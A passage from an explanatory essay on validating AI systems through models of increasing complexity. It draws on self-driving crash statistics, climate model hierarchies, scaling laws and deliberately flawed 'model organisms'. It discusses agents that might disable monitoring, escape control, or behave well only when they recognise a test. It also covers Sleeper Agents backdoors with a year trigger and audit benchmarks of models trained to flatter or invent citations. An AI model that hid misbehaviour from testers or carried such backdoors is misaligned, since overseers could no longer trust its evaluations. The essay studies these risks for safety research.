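# Validating AI systems that cannot be tested directly by using models of increasing complexity

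## Why some behaviour cannot be tested directly

Developers usually find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves by giving it tasks, recording what it does and counting how often it goes wrong. This kind of testing works well for common faults. If a translation system garbles one sentence in fifty, testers will notice within an afternoon. Testing works badly, or not at all, for some of the failures people worry about most. For example, a chatbot might give usable instructions for a weapon once in several million conversations. An agent (an AI system that carries out long sequences of actions by itself, using tools such as a web browser) might switch off its own monitoring if it had a real chance to.

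Four obstacles can prevent a direct test. The failure may be too rare to appear in a test of any practical size. Provoking it may cause the harm that the testers want to prevent. The conditions of use may be too varied to reproduce. Finally, the system may not exist yet, or it may act differently when it is being tested. Engineers who face such problems often work instead with a series of models, from simple ones they understand completely to one close to the real system, and check at each step whether a finding from one level still holds at the next.

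### Two meanings of "model", and some other terms

People who build AI use "model" to mean the trained program, which is the thing being tested. Elsewhere in science and engineering, a model is a simplified representation of something else, such as a map, a scale aircraft in a wind tunnel or a set of equations for heat flow. A small AI model is a model in both senses when researchers study it to learn about a large one.

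The target system is the AI system someone wants to make a claim about, in its real conditions of use. A level is one model in the series, ranked by how much of the target system's complexity it contains.

Many current AI systems contain a language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. To write an answer, the software usually draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same question can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Even a single question therefore has a failure rate, and one good answer is weak evidence about that rate.

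A simulator is software that stands in for a system's surroundings, such as streets and pedestrians for a car, or a mock company with mock email for an office agent. The quantity of interest is the number a decision depends on, such as the rate of serious failures per million conversations after release. Validation means checking whether a model represents reality well enough for a stated purpose, so the same driving simulator could be valid for studying braking distances but useless for studying how pedestrians react to a driverless car.

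### How many clean tests a rare failure requires

If a system fails with probability *p* at each use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 2.996/*n*. Statisticians round this to 3/*n* and call it the rule of three.

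A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests. But a system that fails once in a million uses, and that people use a million times a day, still fails once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Lowering the bound to one failure a year at the same traffic would take more than a billion clean tests.

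In the best-known worked example, *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark for human driving was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the same formula, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

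That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence. If the cars are only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are.

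Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi firm that grew out of Google's project, has driven nearly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. A Tucson news report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The robotaxi may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. Counting this one death raises the distance the binomial formula requires from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

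Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, but it has enough to compare injury crashes with those of human drivers. Clubic also reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, which covered 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. The 2016 arithmetic predicted roughly this pattern. But the cars covered these miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so the company could not have used this evidence when it first decided to remove the driver.

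All of this arithmetic assumes that nothing changes. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND conclusion but notes that it assumes the system stays the same, people keep using it the same way, and accident-free driving is the only evidence. AI developers break the first premise whenever they retrain a system, and strictly they should then start counting again from zero. They can also easily break the assumption that tests are independent. A thousand test questions from one team share that team's blind spots, so they are not a thousand random draws from what the public will ask.

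Some purposes require a stricter standard than the car figures. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate required for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, and considers this impossible with present AI components. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single machine.

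Rare behaviour can still be tested directly if the developer can afford enough trials. Putting three million questions to a chatbot costs far less than driving a car 275 million miles, and estimators that are more efficient than plain sampling can reduce the cost further. The remaining obstacles cannot be overcome by running more trials.

### Obstacles that more tests do not remove

Some behaviour is too dangerous to test directly. A tester cannot find out whether an agent would attack a power grid by connecting it to a real one. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they can take on their own, argues more generally that testing for the gravest dangers in real environments could cause irreversible damage. The tester can build an imitation grid instead, but the test is then only as good as the imitation, and the agent may notice the difference.

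The conditions in which a system is used can make it hard to test even when nothing dangerous is involved. Kalra and Paddock regard extensive driving on public roads as essential because the situations there are so diverse and unpredictable. Waymo's later experience supports this. According to *Data*, the company paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026, saying it had to fix how its cars operated around freeway construction sites. In the insurers' study that Clubic describes, the robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, but 4% more often in Austin. The Austin gap is small and might be chance. Still, an average over several cities is a poor guide to any one of them, and the users of a general-purpose chatbot differ from one another far more than cities do.

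Some behaviour cannot be tested directly because the system does not exist yet. A developer deciding whether to train a much more capable successor, or a government deciding whether to allow it, can examine only current systems. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, compares this to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice. The comparison seems fair, and it suggests when tests on current systems will help, since mouse studies are useful where mice and people share the relevant biology and misleading where they do not.

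A system that is available for testing may still behave differently when tested. Even machines without any intelligence have done this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators could catch this because they could measure emissions on the road and work out how the cheating device operated. Neither method carries over easily to the worst AI failures. Nobody should test whether an AI system would seize control from people by giving it a real opportunity to do so, and the inner workings of these systems are hard to interpret.

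The Cold Takes essay also explains why improvement on a test can be ambiguous. Suppose an AI system deceives its users, and developers see less deception after they change its training. The system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught, so that it now deceives only when nobody can check.

### Whether a test can be both safe and informative

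In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) concluded that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, because it is hard to find out whether such an agent would try to escape human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. *Position*, which draws on their work, describes two ways such a test can go wrong. If the opportunity is real, an unsafe agent may take it, and the damage may be permanent. If the opportunity is fake, an unsafe agent that recognises this may behave harmlessly until a real one comes along, so passing the test doesn't show that an agent is safe.

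Cohen and his co-authors would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the lead author's research centre at Berkeley.

Even if the dilemma is real, tests may still provide some evidence. A pass is uninformative only if an unsafe agent is as likely to pass as a safe one. Suppose that a safe agent always passes, while an unsafe agent recognises nine tests in ten and passes those, but misbehaves in the tenth. If a tester initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, twenty passes should lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 11%, because 0.9²⁰ is roughly 0.12. Testers can also use indirect evidence, such as whether the agent can tell tests from real use, whether it has the skills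 that an escape would require, how weaker relatives of it behave, and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025) does not address the testing dilemma, but it treats expert disagreement about a category of risk as a reason for policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster, which fits this more hopeful view.

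However, this calculation assumes that the twenty tests are independent. If the agent recognises all of them by one shared cue, such as an unrealistically tidy file system, twenty passes provide about as much evidence as one. As agents become more capable, the share of tests they recognise may also rise from nine in ten towards ten in ten, where passes would provide no evidence at all. The reply therefore refutes the claim that no evidence is possible, and it gives developers a reason to collect several unrelated kinds of evidence. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim in the *Science* article, which concerns *sufficiently* capable agents. No one has yet shown that indirect evidence can be strong enough to justify building those agents.

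### A series of models: the curtain air bag

Most products that people trust with their lives have been tested indirectly in some way. Kalra and Paddock mention the curtain air bag, which drops down over a car's side windows in a collision. Its makers cannot stage fatal accidents with live passengers, so they test it at increasing levels of complexity. In component tests, they measure how fast the bag inflates and how much gas it holds across a range of temperatures and directions of impact. Then they put the bag in a whole car and crash the car in a laboratory. They cannot reproduce the last level, a real collision with a real person inside, in a laboratory.

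Each level of testing leaves something out. The component test has no car, and the crash test uses a dummy in place of the passenger and a barrier in place of the other vehicle. The simpler tests are useful because of the links between levels. Inflation time on a bench matters because crash tests show that an airbag that fills fast enough protects the dummy's head, and the dummy matters because its measurements correspond reasonably well to injuries in people. If either link failed, even perfect bench results would not be evidence that people would survive a crash on the road.

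Kalra and Paddock contrast autonomous cars with air bags. An air bag is fairly simple, and engineers can define the conditions in which it has to work and recreate them in a laboratory. An autonomous car is far more complex and meets conditions that nobody can list in advance. A general-purpose AI agent is even harder to test this way, because it can also respond to being tested.

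## Building a series of models from simple to full complexity

Air bag makers can choose their levels of testing fairly easily, because a car can be divided into parts and an engineer can specify what each part has to do. Climate scientists have a harder problem, because they have only one Earth and cannot double the carbon dioxide in its air, observe the effects, and then undo the change. They therefore use a model hierarchy, a connected series of models that ranges from a few equations to programs that need a supercomputer. Engineers who build large machines have a related practice, which they usually draw as a pyramid. Both practices are older than modern AI, and they simplify in different ways.

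### Why climate scientists keep their simple models

A full climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them at each time step. Clouds and many other things are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas.

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate theorist Isaac Held thought that a well-chosen simple model could remain useful to later generations, even though faster computers would soon make the full simulations of his day obsolete.

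Held distinguishes between reproducing something and understanding it. A full model may reproduce tropical rainfall without anyone knowing which of its many formulas are responsible. When it gets something wrong, its builders try changes based on experience and hope that one helps. Held calls this tinkering, though not as an insult. He argues that scientists come to understand a complex system by seeing how its behaviour changes as they add or remove one source of complexity at a time, and that a team that understands its model wastes less effort on guesses. Comparing two full models is a poor substitute because they differ in too many ways at once.

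The steps between levels also have to be small. Held spent much of his career on models of a completely dry atmosphere, but he did not think their results could directly support claims about the real one, so he wanted intermediate models. His example is a model by Frierson and colleagues that includes the heat water vapour releases when it condenses, but leaves out clouds and the effect of vapour on radiation. The researchers ran it with three different formulas for convection (the rising of warm, moist air) and got three distinctly different patterns of tropical rain. Everything else was the same, so the formula must have caused the difference.

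Held also wanted the field to concentrate on fewer simple models. Biologists made fast progress partly because so many of them studied the same few organisms, such as the bacterium *E. coli* and the fruit fly. Climate theorists tended to build a new model for each paper, so only two or three people examined it closely and nobody could relate its results to anyone else's. He recommended elegant models, just elaborate enough to capture a particular source of complexity. But he suggested that the field might need more full-complexity models, because building one involves many choices and nobody knows which are right.

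Cheap computing has since made it easier to ignore this advice. *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies*, a blog post on climate research, distinguishes between using "a" hierarchy and using "the" hierarchy that everyone else uses. Its example is a standard dry model to which two researchers added a more realistic upper atmosphere. Others then made their own variants of that version, each a little further from the original. Reed, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) add in *Why idealized models are more important than ever in Earth system science* that as full models grow more complex, it becomes harder to keep simplified versions working inside the same software. They want the field to make that effort. This seems worthwhile, since a simple and a full version that share their code cannot differ merely because two teams programmed them differently.

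No single series suits every question. Maher, Gerber and colleagues, in *Model hierarchies for understanding atmospheric circulation* (2019), sort models by their equations of motion, by the physical processes they include, and by the scale and resolution of the simulation. Their sequence for physical processes begins with a model of dry air that uses a crude substitute for all heating. The next model adds moisture that has no effect on radiation. Later models let water vapour affect radiation, then add clouds and airborne particles, and finally add the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry. They hold that connections between models make a collection of them a hierarchy, and that a simple model connected to no others is irrelevant.

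### One example, from a line of arithmetic to full models

A planet with a steady temperature must emit as much energy as it absorbs. *Planetary Energy Balance*, a set of lecture notes by Yu, works this out for Earth. Sunlight arrives at 1,370 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts it over the area of a disc but radiates from the whole surface of a sphere, which is four times as large, so the average is 342.5. Earth reflects about 30% of this back into space, which leaves 240. A perfect radiator at temperature *T* emits σ*T*⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and *T* is in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Setting σ*T*⁴ = 240 gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The observed average at the surface is 288 K, or 15 °C.

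The model is therefore 33 degrees too cold. Because it is so simple, the error has few possible causes, and the obvious one is that the modelled planet has no atmosphere. Marshall and Plumb explain in *The global energy balance* that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation and emit it again, which warms the surface.

The next model can include the greenhouse effect as a single layer that lets all sunlight through and absorbs all infrared. To balance the budget, the layer must send 240 watts per square metre out to space, and since it radiates equally in both directions, it also sends 240 down. The surface now receives 480 and settles at 303 K, which is 15 degrees too warm. The greenhouse effect is therefore more than large enough to explain the gap, and the error now comes from assuming that no infrared from the surface escapes. If the layer absorbs only a fraction ε of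 that infrared, the surface balance becomes σ*T*⁴(1 − ε/2) = 240, and choosing ε = 0.77 gives 288 K.

That exact match comes from calibration, which means setting a model's adjustable values from observed data. Adjusting one value was enough to fit the one observation, so the match is not evidence for the model. Testing the model would require a second observation that the modeller had not used.

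Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the United Nations climate panel's assessment, estimate that doubling traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre. Near 255 K, each degree of warming makes a planet emit about 3.8 watts per square metre more (the derivative, 4σ*T*³), so if nothing else changed, the warming would be about 1 °C. The chapter's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

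Feedbacks account for the difference. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. This effect, combined with changes in how temperature falls with height, adds more warming than any other feedback. The effect of clouds is harder to estimate, because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and warming changes where they form and what they consist of.

Uncertainty about clouds has a large effect on the estimate of sensitivity. Sensitivity equals −*F*/λ, where *F* is the extra trapped energy and λ is the change in the planet's net energy intake per degree of warming. Forster and colleagues estimate λ at −1.16 from their understanding of the separate processes, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C. Clouds contribute +0.42 to λ, with a very likely range from −0.10 to +0.94. If everything else stays fixed, the low end of that range gives 2.3 °C of warming and the high end gives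 6.1 °C. The assessment's range is narrower, very likely 2 to 5 °C, because it also uses recorded warming and evidence from ancient climates.

Full models show the same pattern. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) compares 27 of them from what was then the newest generation. In each simulation, the modellers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide and ran the model for 150 simulated years. Zelinka and colleagues plotted each year's energy imbalance against its temperature and fitted a straight line, whose slope is λ. So they used the one-line energy balance to interpret some of the most elaborate models in the field. Sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation. Cloud feedback varied more between models than any other feedback and correlated strongly with their sensitivity.

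Adding detail to the most complex models in the series had not brought their answers closer together. Maher and colleagues point out that the series also has a wide gap here, between simple moist models that leave out clouds and full models that try to include everything about them. They attribute the gap partly to resources, since a single research group can build a simple model but a full one requires a modelling centre.

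### The engineers' pyramid

Engineers who validate a computer simulation of a large machine usually start by breaking the machine into parts. For the cooling system of a power station, they would first test single valves, pipes and pumps, then subsystems, such as a pump driving water around a loop, and finally the complete plant. At each stage they compare the simulation's predictions with measurements and try to resolve any discrepancies before moving on.

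Engineers can gather less evidence about the more complex systems in the series. A valve is cheap, and engineers can test hundreds under exactly controlled conditions, with sensors wherever they like. A complete plant is expensive, has few sensors in useful places and runs under conditions that nobody fully controls. The number of possible situations also grows much faster than any testing budget. If three conditions affect a valve and each has five settings, 125 tests cover every combination. If ten such conditions affect the plant, covering every combination takes almost ten million tests.

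Results from the whole system are also harder to interpret. If a simulation of a plant gives a wrong result, any of its many parts could be at fault, and even a correct result may come from two errors that cancelled out.

Climate modellers know both problems well. In the tropics, a huge cluster of storms drifts east from the Indian Ocean into the Pacific over a month or two, and many full models reproduce it poorly. According to Maher and colleagues, modellers can strengthen it by making convection more sensitive to moisture, but this usually makes the average climate worse. Forster and colleagues give an example of the risk in testing parts separately. Some modelling groups corrected their clouds outside the tropics to agree better with satellite observations. In some of those models, the correction raised the climate sensitivity, and some high-sensitivity models fit the recorded warming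 less well than models with middling values do. One possible explanation is that the old cloud error had been compensating for another error.

Held accepts that testing parts in isolation is the efficient method where it works. Modellers can test the code that calculates radiation through clear air this way, by checking it against far more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements, but they have no comparable standard for convection. Even a part that passes its own test may behave differently once it is connected to the rest. Maher and colleagues report that the same package of cloud formulas can respond differently to warming in a model of a single column of air than in a global model.

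The pyramid therefore simplifies by isolating real parts of the machine, while the climate hierarchy models a whole planet but leaves out some of its processes. An AI agent needs some of each approach. The software around the language model, such as permissions, backups and confirmation prompts, can be separated into parts, as a machine can, so engineers can test those parts in the ordinary way. The trained model does not divide into parts with known functions, so the climate method of simplifying the whole looks more promising for it.

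### Ways to simplify an AI system

An AI system has several sources of complexity that researchers could add or remove. At least six seem important for agents:

- The size of the model, meaning the count of adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers can train a small model many times over and study its internal workings more easily. But it may lack the skill that a failure requires, in which case its good behaviour proves little.
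- The training process. Developers usually train a language model on a vast amount of text and then train it further with examples and rewards. If an agent cuts corners because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, a model that never received such rewards will not show the problem.
- The tools. At the simple end, the model only describes in words what it would do. At the other end it can run any command on a computer.
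- The realism of the environment, from three invented files to a copy of a company's systems with ten years of badly named folders.
- The number of interacting agents. One agent working alone can't be misled by another agent's false report that a backup has finished.
- The length of the task. If an agent goes wrong at one step in a thousand, it has a 1% chance of going wrong somewhere in a ten-step task and a 63% chance in a thousand-step task. In long tasks it may also lose track of early instructions.

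Two settings for each of these already give 64 combinations. Nobody needs to test them all, and some make no sense (a tiny model will fail at a long task). As with climate models, researchers should choose a path from simple to complex based on the question they want to answer, and it helps to change one thing at a time.

### An illustrative series: an agent that might delete live data

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its software, which requires access to several databases. Some are test copies that the agent is allowed to erase, and one holds the live customer records. The company wants to estimate the chance, per task, that the agent permanently deletes live data without permission.

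The simplest level is a calculation on paper. Let *n* be the number of commands in a task, *q* the share of commands that delete something, *e* the chance that the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy when it issues such a command, and *c* the chance that an automatic check catches the error. For small values, the chance of a loss is about *n* × *q* × *e* × (1 − *c*). With invented values of 200 commands, one deletion in 100 commands, one error in 1,000 deletions and a check that catches 90% of errors, the result is one loss in 5,000 tasks.

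Although the calculation contains no AI, it reveals a possible danger. It assumes that the check fails independently of the agent. If the same misleading label causes both to fail, the check catches almost nothing and losses rise towards one in 500 tasks. The company now knows to find out whether the check relies on the same label as the agent.

The higher levels supply the missing numbers and add the complications that the calculation left out.

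| Level | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation on paper | Which things have to go wrong together, and which number matters most | The true value of any of the numbers |
| Small trained model with a toy file system | Whether a suspected cause, such as a reward for speed, can produce wrongful deletions at all | How often the target system makes them, or whether a more capable model would make them for other reasons |
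| The target's own language model, answering written scenarios | Whether it recognises a destructive command, and which wordings mislead it | What it does when it has to act, or after hours of work |
| The full agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) with invented data | The commands it really issues, with no harm done | Mix-ups that only a large and messy system produces |
| A copy of the company's systems, with long tasks and other agents | Confusion between similar names, forgotten instructions, errors that pass from agent to agent | Failures too rare for the number of runs, and anything the copy leaves out, such as interruptions from staff |
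| Live use, where a person must approve every deletion | Attempted deletions under real conditions | What happens after the company removes the approval step |

These levels form a series only if the company checks the links between them. The basic method is the paired test, in which testers run the same scenario at two levels and compare the outcomes. The company can also use results from one level to predict a number at the next, then test the prediction. If the sandbox gives the values above, the agent should *attempt* a wrongful deletion about once in 500 tasks, whether or not a check then stops it. In 5,000 tasks on the copied systems, the company should see about ten attempts.

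If the company sees forty attempts, something added in the copy affects the rate. The testers can look for it by removing the additions one at a time, for instance by shortening the tasks, taking out the other agents, or giving the databases clearer names. Climate scientists do the same when they switch off one process in a model to see whether a storm pattern survives, which some call mechanism denial. If the company sees about ten attempts, the link has some support, though only for attempts and only under the conditions that the copy includes. A smaller test would provide much weaker evidence. In 500 tasks, the expected number of attempts is one, and the company would have a 37% chance of seeing none even if its prediction were exactly right.

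### What could justify each step for trained networks

Besides such checks, biologists and climate modellers have another reason to trust their series. Held notes that, because of evolution, biologists can be confident that much of what they learn from simple organisms applies to complicated ones. Bacteria, flies, mice and people inherited some of the same machinery from common ancestors. Climate modellers rely on physics. Maher and colleagues say they believe in global warming because of very basic physical laws, not because a full model predicts it. Those laws alone give poor estimates, and nobody can yet compare a full model with observations of a much warmer Earth, so they think the hierarchy's purpose is to connect the laws to the full model.

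The mathematics of neural networks may not be enough to play the role that physics plays in climate modelling. Developers know exactly what calculations a trained network performs, and small and large networks use the same kinds of calculation. But climate scientists also know the equations for moving fluids, and they have not been able to use them to predict what clouds will do. Energy conservation is more useful because it holds in both the one-line model and the real Earth, so it constrains the result even when a modeller gets the clouds wrong. No similar law is obvious for how often an agent deletes the wrong database. In this respect, an AI system's behaviour resembles clouds, the part of the climate problem on which full models disagree most.

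Regular trends are another possible link between levels. As developers increase a language model's size and training data, its average error in predicting text tends to fall smoothly, so they can forecast a large model's error from smaller ones. This does link the levels, but only for average error. Behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million hardly affects the average, so a forecast of the average could be excellent without helping to predict that behaviour.

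Models with a shared origin come closest to the biologists' case. When a developer trains two agents further from the same language model, both start with identical internal machinery, which gives researchers some reason to expect that a finding about one will apply to the other. A small and a large model trained separately don't share that starting point, even if they learned from the same text. Their similar training may well lead to similar behaviour, but researchers have to check this for each behaviour that matters.

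This gives the company in the example a reason to simplify the agent's surroundings before it simplifies the agent. The written scenarios, the sandbox and the copied systems can all use the same model that will do the job, so the results don't depend on a theory of how small networks relate to large ones. The company still has to account for the effect of the surroundings, but it can measure much of that with paired tests, as long as the agent does not behave differently because it has recognised the sandbox. The toy model can only show that rewarding speed is enough to cause wrongful deletions, so that testers know what to look for in the real agent. The company should not include the toy model's deletion rate in its estimate.

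## Small and deliberately flawed language models as test subjects

The company in the last example could keep the same language model at most levels and simplify only its surroundings. A developer cannot do this when the target is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that does not exist yet. This method is also poor for finding the cause of a failure, because large models are expensive to retrain and hard to look inside. In both cases, researchers study other networks instead.

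The simplest test subjects are toy networks, which learn a task whose solution a person can write down. Small language models trained the same way as large ones have more of the target system's complexity. Researchers also use model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

### Toy networks with known solutions

Suppose a tiny network is trained to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The correct method is to pair each closing bracket with an earlier opening bracket and check that none are left over. A cruder method is to check only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. If the training examples include no string like ")(", where the counts match but the order is wrong, both methods get every training example right, but they give different answers for ")(". Since the researcher can write down both methods, she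 can look inside the trained network to see which one it uses, then change the training examples and see whether the method changes too.

The same problem affects large networks. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well in training but calculate their answers differently, and therefore behave differently in new situations. The paper draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn. In an idealised kind of training, the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of roughly *n*ℓ + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity.

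Suppose the intended solution has an average error 0.001 lower than a crude one, but a λ 10 higher. The crude solution is favored until 0.001*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, which happens at about 117,000 examples. A short training run and a long one could therefore produce different solutions from the same kind of data. Real training only approximates this theory, but the theory still gives a reason to doubt that a toy network and a large model will work the same way just because they learned from similar examples.

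Researchers have unusual control over toy networks. Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, points out that researchers can simplify the network and the data separately, whereas a physicist has to accept the data that nature provides. They can use a full-sized language model on an artificial task, or give real data to a very simple network. They can also measure both the network's answers and how its internal method develops during training. But a toy network, such as one that checks brackets, lacks nearly everything that makes a frontier model worrying, including the ability to deceive people.

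Liu discusses the common criticism that a finding from a toy model may not hold in a real one, or may hold for entirely different reasons. In one of his examples, a student noticed odd behaviour in an image generator trained on a standard collection of small photographs. The student reproduced it with a tiny network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images, one from each category. He recommends changing one feature at a time until the behaviour changes, much as Held recommended small steps between climate models.

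Toy networks can be useful even when they don't resemble the systems they stand in for. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a view from the philosophy of economics that a toy model can be valuable simply because it shows that something is possible. The bracket network, for example, shows that a network can learn a wrong rule from examples that are all correct.

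### Small models trained like large ones

Small language models have more in common with the target system. Pythia is a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers trained all of them on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) from the same collection. Because the training recipe is fixed, researchers can attribute differences between the models to size. They can also study checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. However, the small models lack many skills, and all eight are plain text predictors that have not had the later training that would turn them into assistants.

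Families like this are useful for forecasting average error, which follows a regular formula:

*L* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *e*

Here *L* is the average error in predicting text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five values from small models. They call such formulas scaling laws.

It is harder to predict how well a large model will do a particular task. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how closely models' results correlated with compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, correlated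 well with compute. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of them.

But a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong answers. When the researchers divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the answer choices, only 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. The share fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong. For example, suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the likeliest wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small model does.

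This is probably a problem for forecasts of misbehaviour too. Whether an agent deletes a database depends on the probability of the delete command and on the probabilities of all the harmless commands it could issue instead.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had more success by predicting test scores from other test scores. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Just three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, which is roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Their method assumes three relationships:

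- *S* ≈ θ log *C* + ν, where *C* is the compute used in training and *S* is the list of a model's three ability scores. Each family has its own θ and ν, because some families gain more ability from the same compute.
- *B* ≈ γ·*S*, where *B* is the model's error on a standard test. This lets researchers work out *S* from published results without knowing *C*.
- log(*E*/(1 − *E*)) ≈ β·*S* + α, where *E* is the error rate on the harder task that they want to predict. All families share the same β and α, so researchers can combine them in one fit.

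The third relationship can explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. If the logarithm of the odds of success rises in equal steps across four models, from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. Someone who had tested only the first two models might conclude that the task was out of reach.

Ruan and his co-authors fitted their equations to 47 weaker models, then used the equations to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even for several tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable. The forecasts they published in May 2024 also matched the results of 20 models released in the following months well. Their test on agents was more limited. They predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models, but held out only two models for one collection and one for the other.

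These results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because an average over many questions is easier to predict than any single question. A rare failure, however, is more like a single question. The three ability scores also measure what a model *can* do, and an agent that can delete a database may never do so. The method could help a developer forecast when models will have the skills that a failure requires. It can't forecast the failure itself if none of the weaker models has shown it, because there would be no data to fit.

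### Knockouts and disease models

If ordinary small models don't show a flaw, researchers can create a model that does. Biologists alter animals for two purposes. In a knockout mouse, they disable one gene to learn what it does. For a disease model, they start with a human disease and look for an alteration that gives mice similar symptoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), researchers who use animals as stand-ins for patients tend to pay more attention to a disease's symptoms than to its origin, and may use such animals even when nobody knows the cause.

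An AI developer makes something like a knockout by leaving out one stage of training, such as the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The best-known early disease model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security holes when it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training.

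Hubinger and colleagues chose the trigger themselves, so they could check directly whether safety training had removed the behaviour. With an ordinary model, a tester who sees no bad behaviour cannot tell whether it is absent or the tests missed it. The flaw in a disease model does not arise naturally, however. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but could not show how likely a model is to develop one without anyone planting it.

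More recently, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models to compare ways of auditing a model for hidden behaviour. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

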